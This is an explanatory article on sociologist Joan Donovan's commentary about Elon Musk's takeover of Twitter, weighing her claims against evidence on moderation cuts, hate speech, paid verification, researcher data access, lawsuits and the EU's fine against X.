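# Joan Donovan on Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter and its remaking as X

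## Joan Donovan and the changes at Twitter after October 2022

Joan Donovan is an American sociologist who studies media manipulation, the use of news and online platforms to push a misleading story into public attention. In October 2022 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought the social network Twitter for $44 billion. He dismissed much of the staff, let banned accounts return, began selling verification badges by subscription and in 2023 renamed the site X. Donovan was at Harvard University at the time of the sale and began commenting on it that autumn, mostly in interviews. She published a newspaper essay on it in November 2024, just after Donald Trump won the US presidential election with Musk's support.

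### Donovan's work before the takeover

Donovan came to the subject through protest movements. According to *Joan Donovan*, a short profile by Data & Society, an independent research institute, Donovan spent several years working alongside activist networks, mapping how protesters communicated and where information got stuck. In *The Twitter dumpster fire, explained*, an interview for the newsletter Popular Information, Donovan told Legum about joining Twitter in 2010 and watching the Occupy Wall Street protesters learn to use it. Donovan led work on media manipulation at Data & Society in 2017 and 2018. Harvard then hired Donovan to run the Technology and Social Change project at the Kennedy School, its school of government. In May 2020, Fortune (2023) reported, Donovan also became research director of the school's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics.

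Donovan's best-known work from those years is *Meme Wars*, a book she wrote with Emily Dreyfuss and Brian Friedberg. It describes how the American far right uses memes, the images and catchphrases that people copy and alter online, to spread disinformation. The book was published in 2022, although some biographical notes date it to 2021. Boston University's *Joan Donovan, Nationally Recognized Expert in Misinformation and Disinformation, Joins BU Faculty* gives the correct year.

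Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads deliberately. Misinformation is a broader term for false material that people spread, whether or not they mean to deceive. The difference matters in Donovan's research because a campaign usually needs a few people who mean to deceive and many more who pass the story on in good faith.

In a talk that Nieman Reports published in edited form, Donovan called the manipulation campaigns on Twitter "bait for journalists". Far-right networks coordinate their posts, the site's ranking algorithms react to the activity, and reporters see a story that seems to be gaining attention. If they cover it, even to debunk it, it reaches people who have never opened Twitter. Donovan thought news organizations were badly placed to respond because each guarded its own brand and seldom passed on a competitor's accurate report.

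When the sale was announced, Twitter had about 330 million active users, far fewer than Facebook or TikTok. But Serino, Stabley and Grabenstein (2022) point out in *What 3 experts think about Elon Musk buying Twitter* that politicians, journalists and activists were unusually active there. That helps explain why a scholar of manipulation would care so much about a fairly small network.

### The dispute over leaving Harvard

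Donovan's Harvard project closed in August 2023, for reasons that are disputed, and Donovan became an assistant professor at Boston University the next month. In Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), Donovan's lawyers alleged that the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, had acted to protect donors with ties to Meta, Facebook's parent company, after Donovan began work on a public archive of leaked Facebook documents. They also pointed to a $500 million gift to Harvard from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the foundation of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. None of the gift went to the Kennedy School. Harvard called the allegations false. According to Montgomery's *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (2023), Harvard said that a faculty member must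 lead every research project, that Donovan was on the staff, and that the school had looked for a faculty leader without success. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who was the project's co-principal investigator, said the disclosure contained "inaccuracies and falsehoods". The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement, according to CJR's *Joan Donovan speaks out about Meta and her ouster from Harvard* (2023). In 2024 Stephanie Lee of the *Chronicle of Higher Education* checked parts of Donovan's account against records. Donovan had written that Elliot Schrage, a former Facebook executive, "monopolized the discussion" at a donors' meeting in October 2021. In passages from Lee's article reprinted by the conservative blog Hot Air (2024), Lee described a recording in which Schrage speaks for three minutes and Donovan answers without interruption for five and a half. Schrage may still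 have been hostile. In Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown*, two people who attended described an aggressive challenge to Donovan's work. Donovan told Lee, "I do stand by what's in the declaration." These disputes concern Donovan's account of leaving Harvard and do not settle whether Donovan was right about Twitter, which readers can check against other evidence.

### What Musk said the purchase was for

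Musk gave free speech as the main reason. The filing with US securities regulators for the original bid, which The Conversation's *Elon Musk's plans for Twitter could make its misinformation problems worse* quoted, described Twitter's potential to be "the platform for free speech around the globe". When Twitter accepted the offer, Musk called free speech "the bedrock of a functioning democracy" and Twitter "the digital town square", in a statement that Warren (2022), in *Free speech, meet Elon Musk's Twitter*, reproduced. The same announcement contained a promise about fake accounts. Musk wanted to improve the site by "defeating the spam bots, and authenticating all humans". (A bot is an account that software runs, often as one of thousands.)

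Musk used "free speech" to mean speech within the law. "Going beyond the law is contrary to the will of the people," he wrote. Szóka and Cohn (2022) criticized this statement in *Musk, Twitter, Why The First Amendment Can't Resolve Content Moderation (Part I)*. Musk added that people who wanted less free speech "will ask the government to pass laws to that effect". Burrus and Bembridge (2022) replied to this remark in *Musk's free speech takeover of Twitter won't necessarily mean freer speech*.

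This would have been a larger change than it sounds. Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts a platform removes, labels, limits or leaves alone. The staff who write and enforce a platform's rules on abuse, fraud and harmful content are usually called trust and safety. In the United States, most of the hateful or false posts they deal with are legal, so a company that removed only illegal material would leave them with much less to do. Szóka and Cohn's example was the torch-lit neo-Nazi march in Charlottesville, Virginia, which the First Amendment obliged the city to allow.

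A second objection was about who gets to speak. David Kaye, a law professor whom Serino and colleagues interviewed in April 2022, said that platforms had started out with few rules and learned that some users drive others away. In Kaye's view, the rules that resulted protect speech because they let more people take part. Musk puts the speaker first and leaves the rest to the courts. The two sides disagree about whether one private user harassing another counts as a loss of free speech, and Musk's statements from that spring do not really address the question.

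The third aim was wider access to verification. Twitter's blue check mark had been free, and it showed that the company had confirmed the identity of an account of public interest (Rauchberg, *Impersonation and parody*, 2022). On 1 November 2022 Musk attacked this as a "lords & peasants system" and offered the mark to anyone for $8 a month. Days later he promised "widespread verification" (AP, *Elon Musk threatens to boot Twitter account impersonators*, 2022). A fee makes a large network of bots expensive to run, but payment alone does not prove who is paying.

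### From Twitter to X

Musk announced his bid for Twitter on 14 April 2022 and signed an agreement with the company on 25 April. He then tried to back out, and Twitter sued. The purchase closed on 27 October, the date given in Science Feedback's *Misinformation superspreaders are thriving on Musk-owned Twitter*. Some accounts give 28 October, when the news was confirmed.

The main changes came within two months. In the first days of November Musk laid off what Fortune (2022) called "a big chunk of the workforce". On 9 November Twitter began selling check marks for $7.99 a month. Accounts with the old mark kept it, so paying customers looked the same as verified public figures. The Examiner's *Twitter's new verification rollout goes about as badly as experts feared* gives the example of a fake Trump account. On 19 November Twitter restored Trump's own account, which it had banned after the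 attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. By mid-December Musk had reinstated "droves of accounts", including those of many far-right conspiracy theorists, according to NPR's *Twitter suspends several journalists who shared information about Musk's jet* (2022).

Donovan commented on two more events in December 2022. Writers chosen by Musk published internal company messages as the Twitter Files, starting on December 2 according to ProMarket's *What's actually in the Twitter Files?* (2023). On December 15, Twitter suspended several journalists who had reported on an account that tracked Musk's private jet. Musk restored some of their accounts within two days, after polling users.

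In February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access to its API (application programming interface), which researchers used to collect posts in bulk. It renamed the platform from Twitter to X that July.

X has changed owners since, but always between companies that Musk runs. In March 2025 Musk put X under xAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes the Grok chatbot. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and first sold shares to the public on 12 June. By then X was a loss-making part of a company that investors valued at $2.1 trillion, according to AP's *From rockets to brain implants* (2026). Reports differ on a name change in July. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported that xAI had taken the new name, while Hutchinson (2026), in *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI*, applied it to the whole group. They do not differ about X, which is part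 of the combined company, and in October Sharp (2026), in *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX*, still listed xAI under SpaceX. In late 2026 X therefore belongs to a company with public shareholders, as it did before Musk bought it, but Musk is now the chief executive.

### What Donovan said, and when

Donovan's main statements on the takeover are few enough to list.

- **October 2022, Nieman Reports.** In the talk about bait for journalists, given to journalists on a Harvard fellowship, Donovan argued that reporters supply most of Twitter's value and could organize to take it elsewhere.
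- **Probably November 2022, Harvard Kennedy School's website.** In a question-and-answer piece that Harvard Kennedy School published "a few weeks" into the new ownership, Donovan said that Musk had really bought "the social networks that are already on Twitter" and had dismantled the teams that moderated them. Donovan also asked for a law on interoperability, the ability of users on one service to reach people on another.
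- **17 December 2022, NPR.** Donovan discussed the suspended journalists on the radio programme *All Things Considered* and expected "more of these shenanigans, and not less", as Michigan Public (2022) reported.
- **December 2022 or soon after, Popular Information.** Donovan told Legum that who owns a platform affects the quality of the news on it, and criticized the release of the Twitter Files.
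- **11 November 2024, the *Guardian*.** In an essay whose date and outlet appear in Currier (2024), in *First came the bots, then came the bosses*, Donovan turned to platform owners as sources of disinformation.

The list is not complete. Donovan also wrote an opinion piece for Politico in December 2022, for instance.

Of these five statements, only the first, a talk, could date from before the sale closed on 27 October. Nieman Reports gives the month of the talk but not the day. Donovan speaks in it of Musk making money from users' clicks, which suggests that the sale was complete or very near, but people had been talking about Musk's Twitter since April. The safest reading is that she gave the talk at about the time of the closing.

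The timing of Donovan's statements affects how much credit she can get for foresight. The layoffs had already happened when she said that Musk had dismantled the moderation teams, so that remark can be judged only as a description. Her comment to NPR was a forecast for a stated period, "the next couple of months". She also warned Legum that reliable news would become harder to pick out on Twitter, but gave no date by which to check that forecast. Some other people made forecasts before the sale closed. In April 2022, Kaye told Serino and colleagues that Trump and white supremacists might return to the site. Donovan was not among the experts in that article.

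The statements listed here include very little from Donovan on two of the changes, verification and charging for data access. On verification, there is little more than a remark to Harvard Kennedy School that people were "more afraid than ever of being impersonated". Juliette Kayyem, a Harvard colleague who works on homeland security, makes the fuller argument on the same page that unverified accounts could lead to deaths in an emergency. Donovan's point about Twitter data there was that many researchers treat the site as more representative of society than it is, and it came months before the company began charging for access.

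## Fewer moderators, returned accounts and paid verification

Donovan gave the fullest account of what the staff cuts would do in the Harvard Kennedy School interview. Donovan said that Musk had dismantled much of a decade's work on engineering teams for moderation and curation, so that "you just don't have the same intellect working at that company", and that hate, harassment and incitement on the site were "already getting worse". Donovan's lab worried most that such material moves people "from the wires to the weeds", meaning from talk online to doing "something dangerous" in person.

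Together, these remarks suggest that Twitter's loss of staff and expertise led to more abuse, some of which ends in violence. Donovan does not quite say that the staff losses caused the growth in abuse, and in the interview calls them "the other real issue" alongside it. Most readers will connect the two, especially since Donovan's answers appear under the heading "The cost of losing moderation and curation". The case for worrying about the layoffs depends on that connection, so each step is worth testing.

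### How deep the cuts went

The layoffs of 4 November 2022 halved Twitter's staff. Yoel Roth, then the head of trust and safety, tweeted that they had affected only 15 percent of his department, according to Fortune (2022). Twitter then cut an undisclosed number of contractors. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation, pointed out at the time that "almost all moderation agents are contractors".

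Better numbers came from Australia, where the online safety regulator, eSafety, used a legal notice to make the company answer questions. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* summarized the answers in January 2024. Since the sale, trust and safety staff had fallen by 30 percent worldwide, directly employed moderators by 52 percent, and engineers working on trust and safety by 80 percent. The company had no full-time staff working only on hateful conduct, though it said broader teams covered the subject. These are the company's own figures, and eSafety complained that several of its first answers were wrong or incomplete. If the figures are accurate, they fit Donovan's description fairly well, because she was talking about engineering teams when she used the word "dismantled." The word is too strong for the trust and safety department as a whole, which kept 70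 percent of its staff.

After resigning in November 2022, Roth described the same weeks differently in *I Was the Head of Trust and Safety at Twitter*. Roth wrote that Twitter's rules still banned "a wide range of lawful but awful speech". A wave of racist and antisemitic trolling had followed the sale, and companies including General Mills and Audi had slowed or paused their advertising. Musk responded by letting Roth's team remove more hate speech than before. By some measures, Roth wrote, Twitter was "actually safer under Mr. Musk".

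Roth was judging his own team's work and did not specify the measures in the essay. Still, it is first-hand evidence that fewer staff did not immediately mean less enforcement. In Roth's view, Musk had little choice because advertising brought in 90 percent of revenue, European regulators could impose heavy fines, and Apple and Google could drop the app from their stores. Donovan's argument was about expertise and did not address these outside pressures.

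### Networked incitement and the January 6 documents

Donovan has researched the last step, from online talk to violence. Networked incitement is Donovan's term for leaders and followers using social media to call for and coordinate political violence. In *How Networked Incitement Fueled the January 6 Capitol Insurrection*, a January 2024 essay reprinted in Scientific American, Donovan distinguishes it from incitement in the legal sense, where an inflammatory statement comes immediately before the unlawful act. Trump made his call more than two weeks ahead, tweeting on 19 December 2020 about a protest in Washington on 6 January: "Be there, will be wild!" His supporters then used social media to share rides and split hotel costs.

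The evidence comes from a July 2022 working paper, *President Trump Is Calling Us to Fight*, for which Donovan, Fagan and Lee (2022) read 469 court documents covering 417 people charged over the attack on the Capitol. Most were law enforcement officers' statements of the case against a defendant, and the rest were sentencing memoranda from defense lawyers. The researchers started with 17 possible motives, added and merged categories as they read, and ended with 15. One defendant could have several motives.

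The two most common motives were support for Trump and the belief that the 2020 election was rigged, each appearing in the documents of 20.6 percent of defendants. A desire for revolution or civil war followed at 7.9 percent, and a wish to take part in something historic at 7.4 percent. QAnon, the conspiracy theory in which Trump fights a secret ring of child abusers, was a motive for only 4.1 percent. The researchers counted 35 instances of defendants saying they were following Trump's orders, and five references to the "wild" tweet.

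The researchers warn that these numbers show trends in the documents and do not describe the crowd as a whole. An officer writing up a trespass or an assault may have left out the motive. Donovan has sometimes stated the result more strongly than the data allow. The 2024 essay says that defendants "overwhelmingly" cited support for Trump, and cited stopping a rigged election in equal measure. Carley, in *Social media's 'networked incitement' the latest challenge to democracy*, reported Donovan as saying that a majority had these aims. The two shares add up to at most 41 percent, and to less if some defendants gave both reasons. Donovan's statement to PEN America after the 2024 election that "a lot of people went because Trump told them to" is closer to the data.

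The paper supports the idea that a leader's posts can get people to travel and fight. It doesn't show what happens when a platform loses its moderators, because the attack took place 21 months before Musk bought Twitter. If anything, it makes the link between losing moderators and mobilization look weaker, since Twitter had its moderation teams in December 2020 and they did not prevent the mobilization. Donovan and colleagues also judged Trump's use of Facebook "equally pivotal", so changes at Twitter would affect only part of how people are mobilized.

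### Banned accounts return

Trump's return is the decision most directly connected with Donovan's research, because Twitter had banned him for fear that he would incite more violence. Musk had promised that a content moderation council would settle such cases, but he polled users instead. About 52 percent of more than 15 million votes favored Trump's return, according to Axios' *Musk reinstates Trump's Twitter account after poll* (2022), and Musk restored the account within minutes of the result.

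Donovan told the *Washington Post* that this would "open up the floodgates to incredibly obnoxious behavior". Donovan also argued that Trump's supporters had scattered across small right-wing sites after the ban, and that Twitter could bring them back together in a place that journalists watched all day. "The people he's mobilizing have not gone away," Donovan said.

Trump did have a much larger reach on Twitter, with more than 88 million followers before the ban, compared with about 4 million on Truth Social, the network he set up afterwards. But the prediction would come true only if Trump started posting again, and on the day of his reinstatement he said he saw no reason to. Donovan allowed for this, saying much would depend on how far Trump would go to get attention.

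Days later Musk ran a second poll, on a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts, and 72.4 percent of about 3.1 million voters approved. Donovan's known comments are about Trump's return, not the wider amnesty. Axios' *Musk's Twitter "amnesty" plan for suspended accounts alarms activists* (2022) reported that Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, predicted that only "superspreaders of hate, abuse and harassment" would benefit.

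The available counts suggest something more mixed. In June 2023 eSafety cited reports that Twitter had restored 62,000 accounts, 75 of them with over a million followers. Twitter told the regulator it had restored 6,103, which eSafety took to mean accounts in Australia. Twitter had originally suspended 194 of these, or about 3 percent, for hateful conduct. By number of accounts, then, Ahmed's "only" was wrong, at least in Australia. But these numbers don't account for audience size, and one account with a million followers may matter more than thousands of small ones. Twitter also told eSafety that it had placed none of the restored accounts under additional scrutiny.

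### The Twitter Files

Donovan objected mainly to how Musk had selected and framed the Twitter Files. In the interview with Legum, Donovan said Musk had picked "a couple of ideologically friendly content creators" to leak internal messages. The resulting story made it seem that former executives had ignored child abuse material because they were busy rooting out political speech they disliked. Donovan called this "pedo-baiting" and compared it to QAnon and to Musk's earlier allegations against a man who had tried to help children trapped in a cave. Donovan warned that pedo-baiting leads to "swarming behavior online as well as face-to-face confrontations".

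Here too, online material could lead to action offline, the move "from the wires to the weeds", but the cause was different. Twitter's owner had chosen what to release and to whom; moderators had not failed to take a post down. A fully staffed trust and safety department could hardly have overruled him. So if Donovan was right about the Files, the lesson is more about ownership than staffing. In that interview she argued from precedents and did not point to a confrontation that the Files had caused.

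### What the check mark certified

Donovan mentioned impersonation to explain why people were putting their accounts "to sleep" instead of deleting them. Others have documented the change to verification in detail.

Twitter introduced the check mark in 2009, after finding that removing impostors once they appeared was not enough. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the old and new rules in *Account Verification on Social Media*. Under the old rules, the owner of a notable account had to prove their identity, for instance by sending in a picture of a driver's license. Under the new ones, a paying subscriber did not have to prove their identity, but needed a confirmed phone number and an account more than 90 days old, a minimum that Twitter later reduced to 30. The account also could not impersonate anyone or have recently changed its name or photo.

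This meant that an impostor could pay $8, copy a company's name and get the sign that users had learned to read as a confirmed identity. One such account posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove it, and in that time Eli Lilly lost billions of dollars in market value. Xiao and colleagues say it is hard to establish that the tweet moved the share price. By 11 November the paid service was unavailable, after a flood of impostors that Twitter "itself had approved" (Ortutay, 2022).

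Two months later, in January 2023, Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults. They found that 52 percent still wrongly thought a blue check on Twitter required confirmation of identity, while 57 percent knew it required payment. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must have believed both.

The same team also studied who got the new checks. They identified the 2.85 million accounts behind 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022, and recorded which had a blue check just before the change and which had one the following January. Accounts that posted conservative content, praised Musk or promoted cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to have gained one. The first two groups may just have wanted to support the new owner. The cryptocurrency result is more worrying because someone selling a speculative asset profits from looking trustworthy,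 and Xiao and colleagues suspected that sellers were deliberately exploiting the confusion.

Czopek (2023) found in a review of Musk's first year that X's algorithm also gave priority to posts from paying accounts. The European Commission later ruled against X partly because of the check mark.

### Hate speech and misinformation after the sale

Donovan said in late 2022 that abuse was already getting worse, without giving figures. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) report the longest measurement in *X under Musk's leadership*, covering January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They searched short, randomly chosen stretches of each day for English-language posts containing slurs. They then used Google's Perspective software, which scores text for toxicity, to filter out posts that were probably harmless. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly hateful.

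The weekly number of such posts was about 50 percent higher after the purchase, while posts overall rose by 8 percent. Without the worst week, the increase was 44 percent. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42 percent and those with homophobic slurs by about 30 percent. Posts with a transphobic slur more than tripled, from a much lower base. The method misses coded language and posts in languages other than English, which make up most posts on X.

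X's policy was "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning that it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people. On 2 December 2022 Musk tweeted that views of hate speech "continue to decline". A count of hateful posts cannot refute that claim because it doesn't measure views. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which correlated moderately with views in the 2023 data (0.61). Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent. Likes per hateful post rose from 2.4 to 2.7, a change at the edge of statistical significance, and reposts did not change significantly.

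If X had been hiding hateful posts effectively, likes per post should have fallen. That they didn't is decent evidence against the company's claim for the period as a whole, but weaker evidence against what Musk said about the first five weeks, when, by Roth's account, the remaining staff were removing more than usual. X could settle the matter by publishing the earlier view counts.

Musk also promised to defeat the spam bots, but Hickey and colleagues found no significant fall in coordinated activity after the purchase. They used three methods to find accounts that acted together, for example by posting the same hashtags in the same order. Randomly chosen accounts looked somewhat more like bots after the purchase, though that comparison used only 100 accounts from each period.

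The best comparison for misinformation comes from Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization. From September to December 2022, it tracked 490 accounts that had repeatedly shared false stories, with established news organizations as a control group. After the sale, interactions per tweet rose 42 percent for the misinformation accounts and fell 6 percent for the news organizations. The gains went mostly to accounts that were already large, and about four in ten misinformation accounts got fewer interactions. Interactions include replies, some of which will have been hostile, so the figure measures attention rather than agreement.

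X's main alternative to moderation by staff is Community Notes. Users propose a correction to a post, and X displays it once enough people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. The system existed as Birdwatch before Musk took over, and he expanded it worldwide. *Verified Accounts on X Are Thriving As They Spread Israel-Hamas Conflict Misinformation*, by ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center, examined the system during the first month of the war in 2023 and found that about 80 percent of the 2,000 debunked posts reviewed had no note. A breaking war is a hard test, and the figure doesn't show whether a note slows a false post once it appears. Notes are also meant to correct factual errors, which a slur does not contain, so they could not replace the staff whose loss Donovan was describing.

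### Whether the staff cuts were the cause

The loss of moderators does not easily explain the first increases in hate speech and in attention to the misinformation accounts. Hate speech began rising just before Musk took over, when nobody had yet lost a job. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules, since Musk had promised them. Attention to the misinformation accounts almost doubled overnight when the sale closed, a week before the layoffs of 4 November. Science Feedback found that Musk had replied to popular tweets from four of the five accounts that gained most. The US midterm elections also fell in those weeks, and the returning accounts and paid badges arrived soon afterwards. Because these changes came so close together, before-and-after averages cannot isolate the effect of any one of them, and neither group of researchers claims to have done so.

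The cuts are more likely to explain why the increase lasted. Hate speech stayed high until at least May 2023, long after the excitement of the sale should have faded. But there are other possible explanations, such as changes to the written rules that Roth had described. In April 2023 the company deleted protections for transgender people from its policy on hateful conduct, and a full staff would have had to apply the new policy too.

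The most direct evidence on staffing is the company's response time to user reports of abuse. The company told eSafety that after the acquisition, its median response slowed by 20 percent for reports about hateful tweets and by 75 percent for reports about direct messages. Because direct messages are private, it relied entirely on user reports to find hateful conduct in them. Slower responses are to be expected after losing half the directly employed moderators, and they support Donovan's narrower point that Twitter had become less able to deal with abuse.

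## Journalists and researchers: suspensions, data access and leaving the platform

Twitter could still enforce a rule quickly when Musk took an interest. In mid-December 2022 it banned @ElonJet, an account where a 20-year-old student in Florida used public information to post the movements of Musk's private jet. Musk said a "crazy stalker" in Los Angeles had used the account to follow one of his children. On the evening of 15 December Twitter then suspended reporters who had covered the dispute or Musk's business, including Drew Harwell of the *Washington Post* and Ryan Mac of the *New York Times*.

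Musk denied that he was retaliating for critical coverage, according to NPR's *Elon Musk reinstates suspended journalists on Twitter after backlash* (2022). He called the posts a "physical safety violation" that could lead to doxxing, or publishing someone's personal information so that others can harass them.

### Donovan and the suspended journalists

That evening Donovan was hosting a live audio conversation on Twitter with two of the suspended reporters, who could still take part because of a glitch, when Musk joined. Donovan recalled in Iowa Public Radio's *Elon Musk suspends — then restores — the Twitter accounts of several journalists* that he told them journalists would no longer be a protected class, took a question from Harwell and hung up. Fifteen or 20 minutes later, live audio went down across the site. Donovan took this as a sign of how much control Musk had, and said that content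 moderation was now "going to be subject to his whims".

The shutdown is not very strong evidence for that, because Twitter might have wanted to fix the glitch. The poll is better evidence. Musk asked users whether to lift the suspensions at once or after seven more days, and 58.7 percent chose at once. Letting whoever saw the poll decide would have been strange if the posts had put a child in danger.

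Donovan accepted part of Musk's complaint. Donovan said that journalists deal every day with strangers who look for their personal details and then threaten them, and that Musk was reacting to the same thing. But the suspended reporters had been covering a story of public interest.

Donovan predicted more such "shenanigans" over the next couple of months, and another case followed within hours, though her forecast was broad enough that it took little to confirm it. On the evening of 17 December, the day NPR broadcast the interview, Twitter briefly suspended Taylor Lorenz of the *Washington Post*, apparently after she had asked Musk to comment on a story.

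Donovan also suggested that people think of social media less as public space and more as a fast-food restaurant, with managers and a code of conduct. This is a useful correction to Musk's "digital town square", but it is awkward for the reporters, because a restaurant can throw people out. If the comparison is right, journalists should have somewhere else to go.

### What researchers lost in 2023

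Researchers depended on Twitter for data. Through the API, many users could download up to two million tweets a month for free, drawn from the previous week, and universities got far more. Reports of the academic allowance range from about 10 million tweets a month (Reuters in The Japan Times, 2023) to 100 million (Nieman Lab) to unlimited (Michigan Public's *Twitter's new data access rules will make social media research harder*).

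On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that free access to its data would end a week later, but it then delayed the change several times. In the final price list, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, and plans for large users cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. The $100 plan provided a thousandth of the old allowance, even by the lowest figure for that allowance. Xiao and colleagues used 15 million tweets to study who had gained check marks, which would take 125 years to collect at 10,000 a month.

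Musk said the fee would limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators" (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). Kaicheng Yang of Indiana University, who led the development of the bot-detection tool Botometer, doubted that it would. Yang said many people who sell bots don't need the API because they run the ordinary Twitter app on simulated Android phones. People trying to find the bots do need it. Musk soon promised to keep access free for bots "providing good content", but researchers got no such exemption. Musk had once cited Botometer in arguing about how many bots Twitter had, but according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), it had effectively stopped working by the end of the year.

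In the company's defense, Twitter had given researchers much more access to data than other large platforms did. Libby Hemphill of the University of Michigan told Hendrix that she understood the need to make money from the data but objected to the week's notice.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics and journalists that had campaigned against the change, later surveyed 167 researchers, who reported canceling, suspending or changing more than 100 projects. Some of those projects moved to other platforms, so not all of them were lost. The survey was aimed at people affected by the new policies, so its results can't be used to estimate what share of all Twitter research stopped. Josephine Lukito, one of the researchers behind the survey, told CJR that all research on Twitter had "effectively ended". That is too strong, since Lukito also mentioned colleagues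 who were still working with the paid plans. Lukito objected that their samples were too small to support general conclusions.

Donovan does not appear to have commented publicly on the fee, but had already warned Harvard Kennedy School against relying too much on Twitter data. Donovan's team combined sources because people use several platforms at once. That makes the data "a bit messier", Donovan said, "but we get better results".

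The field's history supports this. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumors at the University of Washington, recalled that between 2010 and 2015 about half the papers at some social computing conferences were about Twitter, "because that was the data that we had access to". Losing that free data might push some researchers toward the kind of work that Donovan preferred.

But someone who studies several platforms still needs Twitter to be one of them. Starbird's team used it to see which stories from smaller sites were reaching a wider public. The main alternatives in the Coalition's survey were Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, and none of them provides as much data as Twitter did. TikTok also asks researchers to submit their projects to the company first. Some questions, such as whether hate speech on Twitter rose after the sale, can't be answered with data from another platform. Donovan's caution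 reduces the loss for research about society in general, but does very little to reduce it for research about what Musk did to Twitter.

### The suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the site and whose head had criticized the return of banned accounts. X accused the Center of breach of contract and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, according to Gowri Nayar of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the Center in court. The dispute was partly about scraping, the automated collection of posts. X said scraping broke its terms of service, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also supported the Center.

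X also accused the Center of running a "scare campaign" to drive advertisers away, and said this had cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

Donovan told PEN America after the 2024 election that Musk was "really just looking to deplete the resources of this organization", and that someone that rich could use lawsuits to distract from the harm he was causing. Donovan raised the case while advising journalists to look into liability insurance and find out how their news organization checks facts.

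By then Judge Charles Breyer had already dismissed the suit. In his March 2024 ruling, he called it "evident" that X had sued to silence its critics and punish them for their speech, according to Stempel in *Musk's X Corp appeals dismissal of lawsuit against anti-hate group*. This comes close to what Donovan said, though she was describing a method of punishing critics rather than the wish to do so. A lawsuit can use up a small organization's money even if the plaintiff loses, so the dismissal doesn't show whether Musk intended that.

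The closest available substitute for the Center's legal bills is a statement by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that X has also sued, that it has spent millions of dollars fighting the company. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had stopped X from pursuing Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Defending cases in several countries is expensive even for a defendant who is in the right.

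The alternative explanation is that X wanted its advertising revenue back. It had certainly lost advertisers, but it would be hard to show how much of the damage came from the Center's reports, because advertisers had other reasons to leave. Some paused their ads in November 2022 because of the trolling that followed the sale. Michigan Public reported that Walmart, Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising a year later, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post.

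Donovan also told PEN America that nothing the Center had done was illegal. That went a little further than the courts had, because X had appealed. In 2026, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for damages against the Center and its co-defendant, the European Climate Foundation, and another doubted that the two nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No ruling was known as of early December 2026, more than three years after X sued.

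The suit worried other researchers. Sheila Dang of Reuters reported that 104 of the 167 people in the Coalition's survey, or 62 percent, were concerned about legal action over their data or findings. Lukito recalled the figure as about half or a little more.

### The European Commission's fine

European regulators have tried to force X to release some of this data. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to give researchers access to public data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against X.

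The Commission found three breaches, as Pingen (2026) summarized in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X's paid check mark deceived users and exposed them to scams, its advertisement archive was opaque and unreliable, and the company had failed to give researchers the access they were due. The check mark accounted for €45 million of the fine, researcher access for €40 million and the archive for €35 million, according to the blog post *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (2025). The Commission could have fined X up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

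The same post reports that the data X had withheld included figures on likes and views. Hickey and colleagues had lacked the view figures for the months before the sale.

X has contested the fine but also agreed to change. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reported that the EU's General Court registered three challenges in February 2026, one by Musk and two by companies in his group. In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in court. The Commission answered that it was ready to defend its decision, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The General Court had not ruled by then.

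During the suspensions of December 2022, Věra Jourová, then a vice president of the Commission, warned Twitter of "sanctions, soon" under the same law. The sanctions came three years later, for other violations. They don't include the reform Donovan wanted most, making it easier for users to leave.

### Why people stay

Donovan told Harvard Kennedy School that with the money Musk had spent, he could have built a platform like Twitter with "all the bells and whistles you could ever want", but he would have lacked the people and the connections they had built over years. On this view, the $44 billion mostly paid for relationships among users, who can't easily take them elsewhere. This is usually called lock-in, where each person stays because the others are there, even if many would prefer to be somewhere else.

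In November 2022, Trump's following on Truth Social was less than a twentieth of his following on Twitter, which gives a rough idea of how much of an audience someone can lose by leaving. Many of the Twitter accounts were probably inactive, and one person can follow him on both platforms. Still, if a former president loses that much of his audience, a local reporter who leaves can't expect to keep much of theirs.

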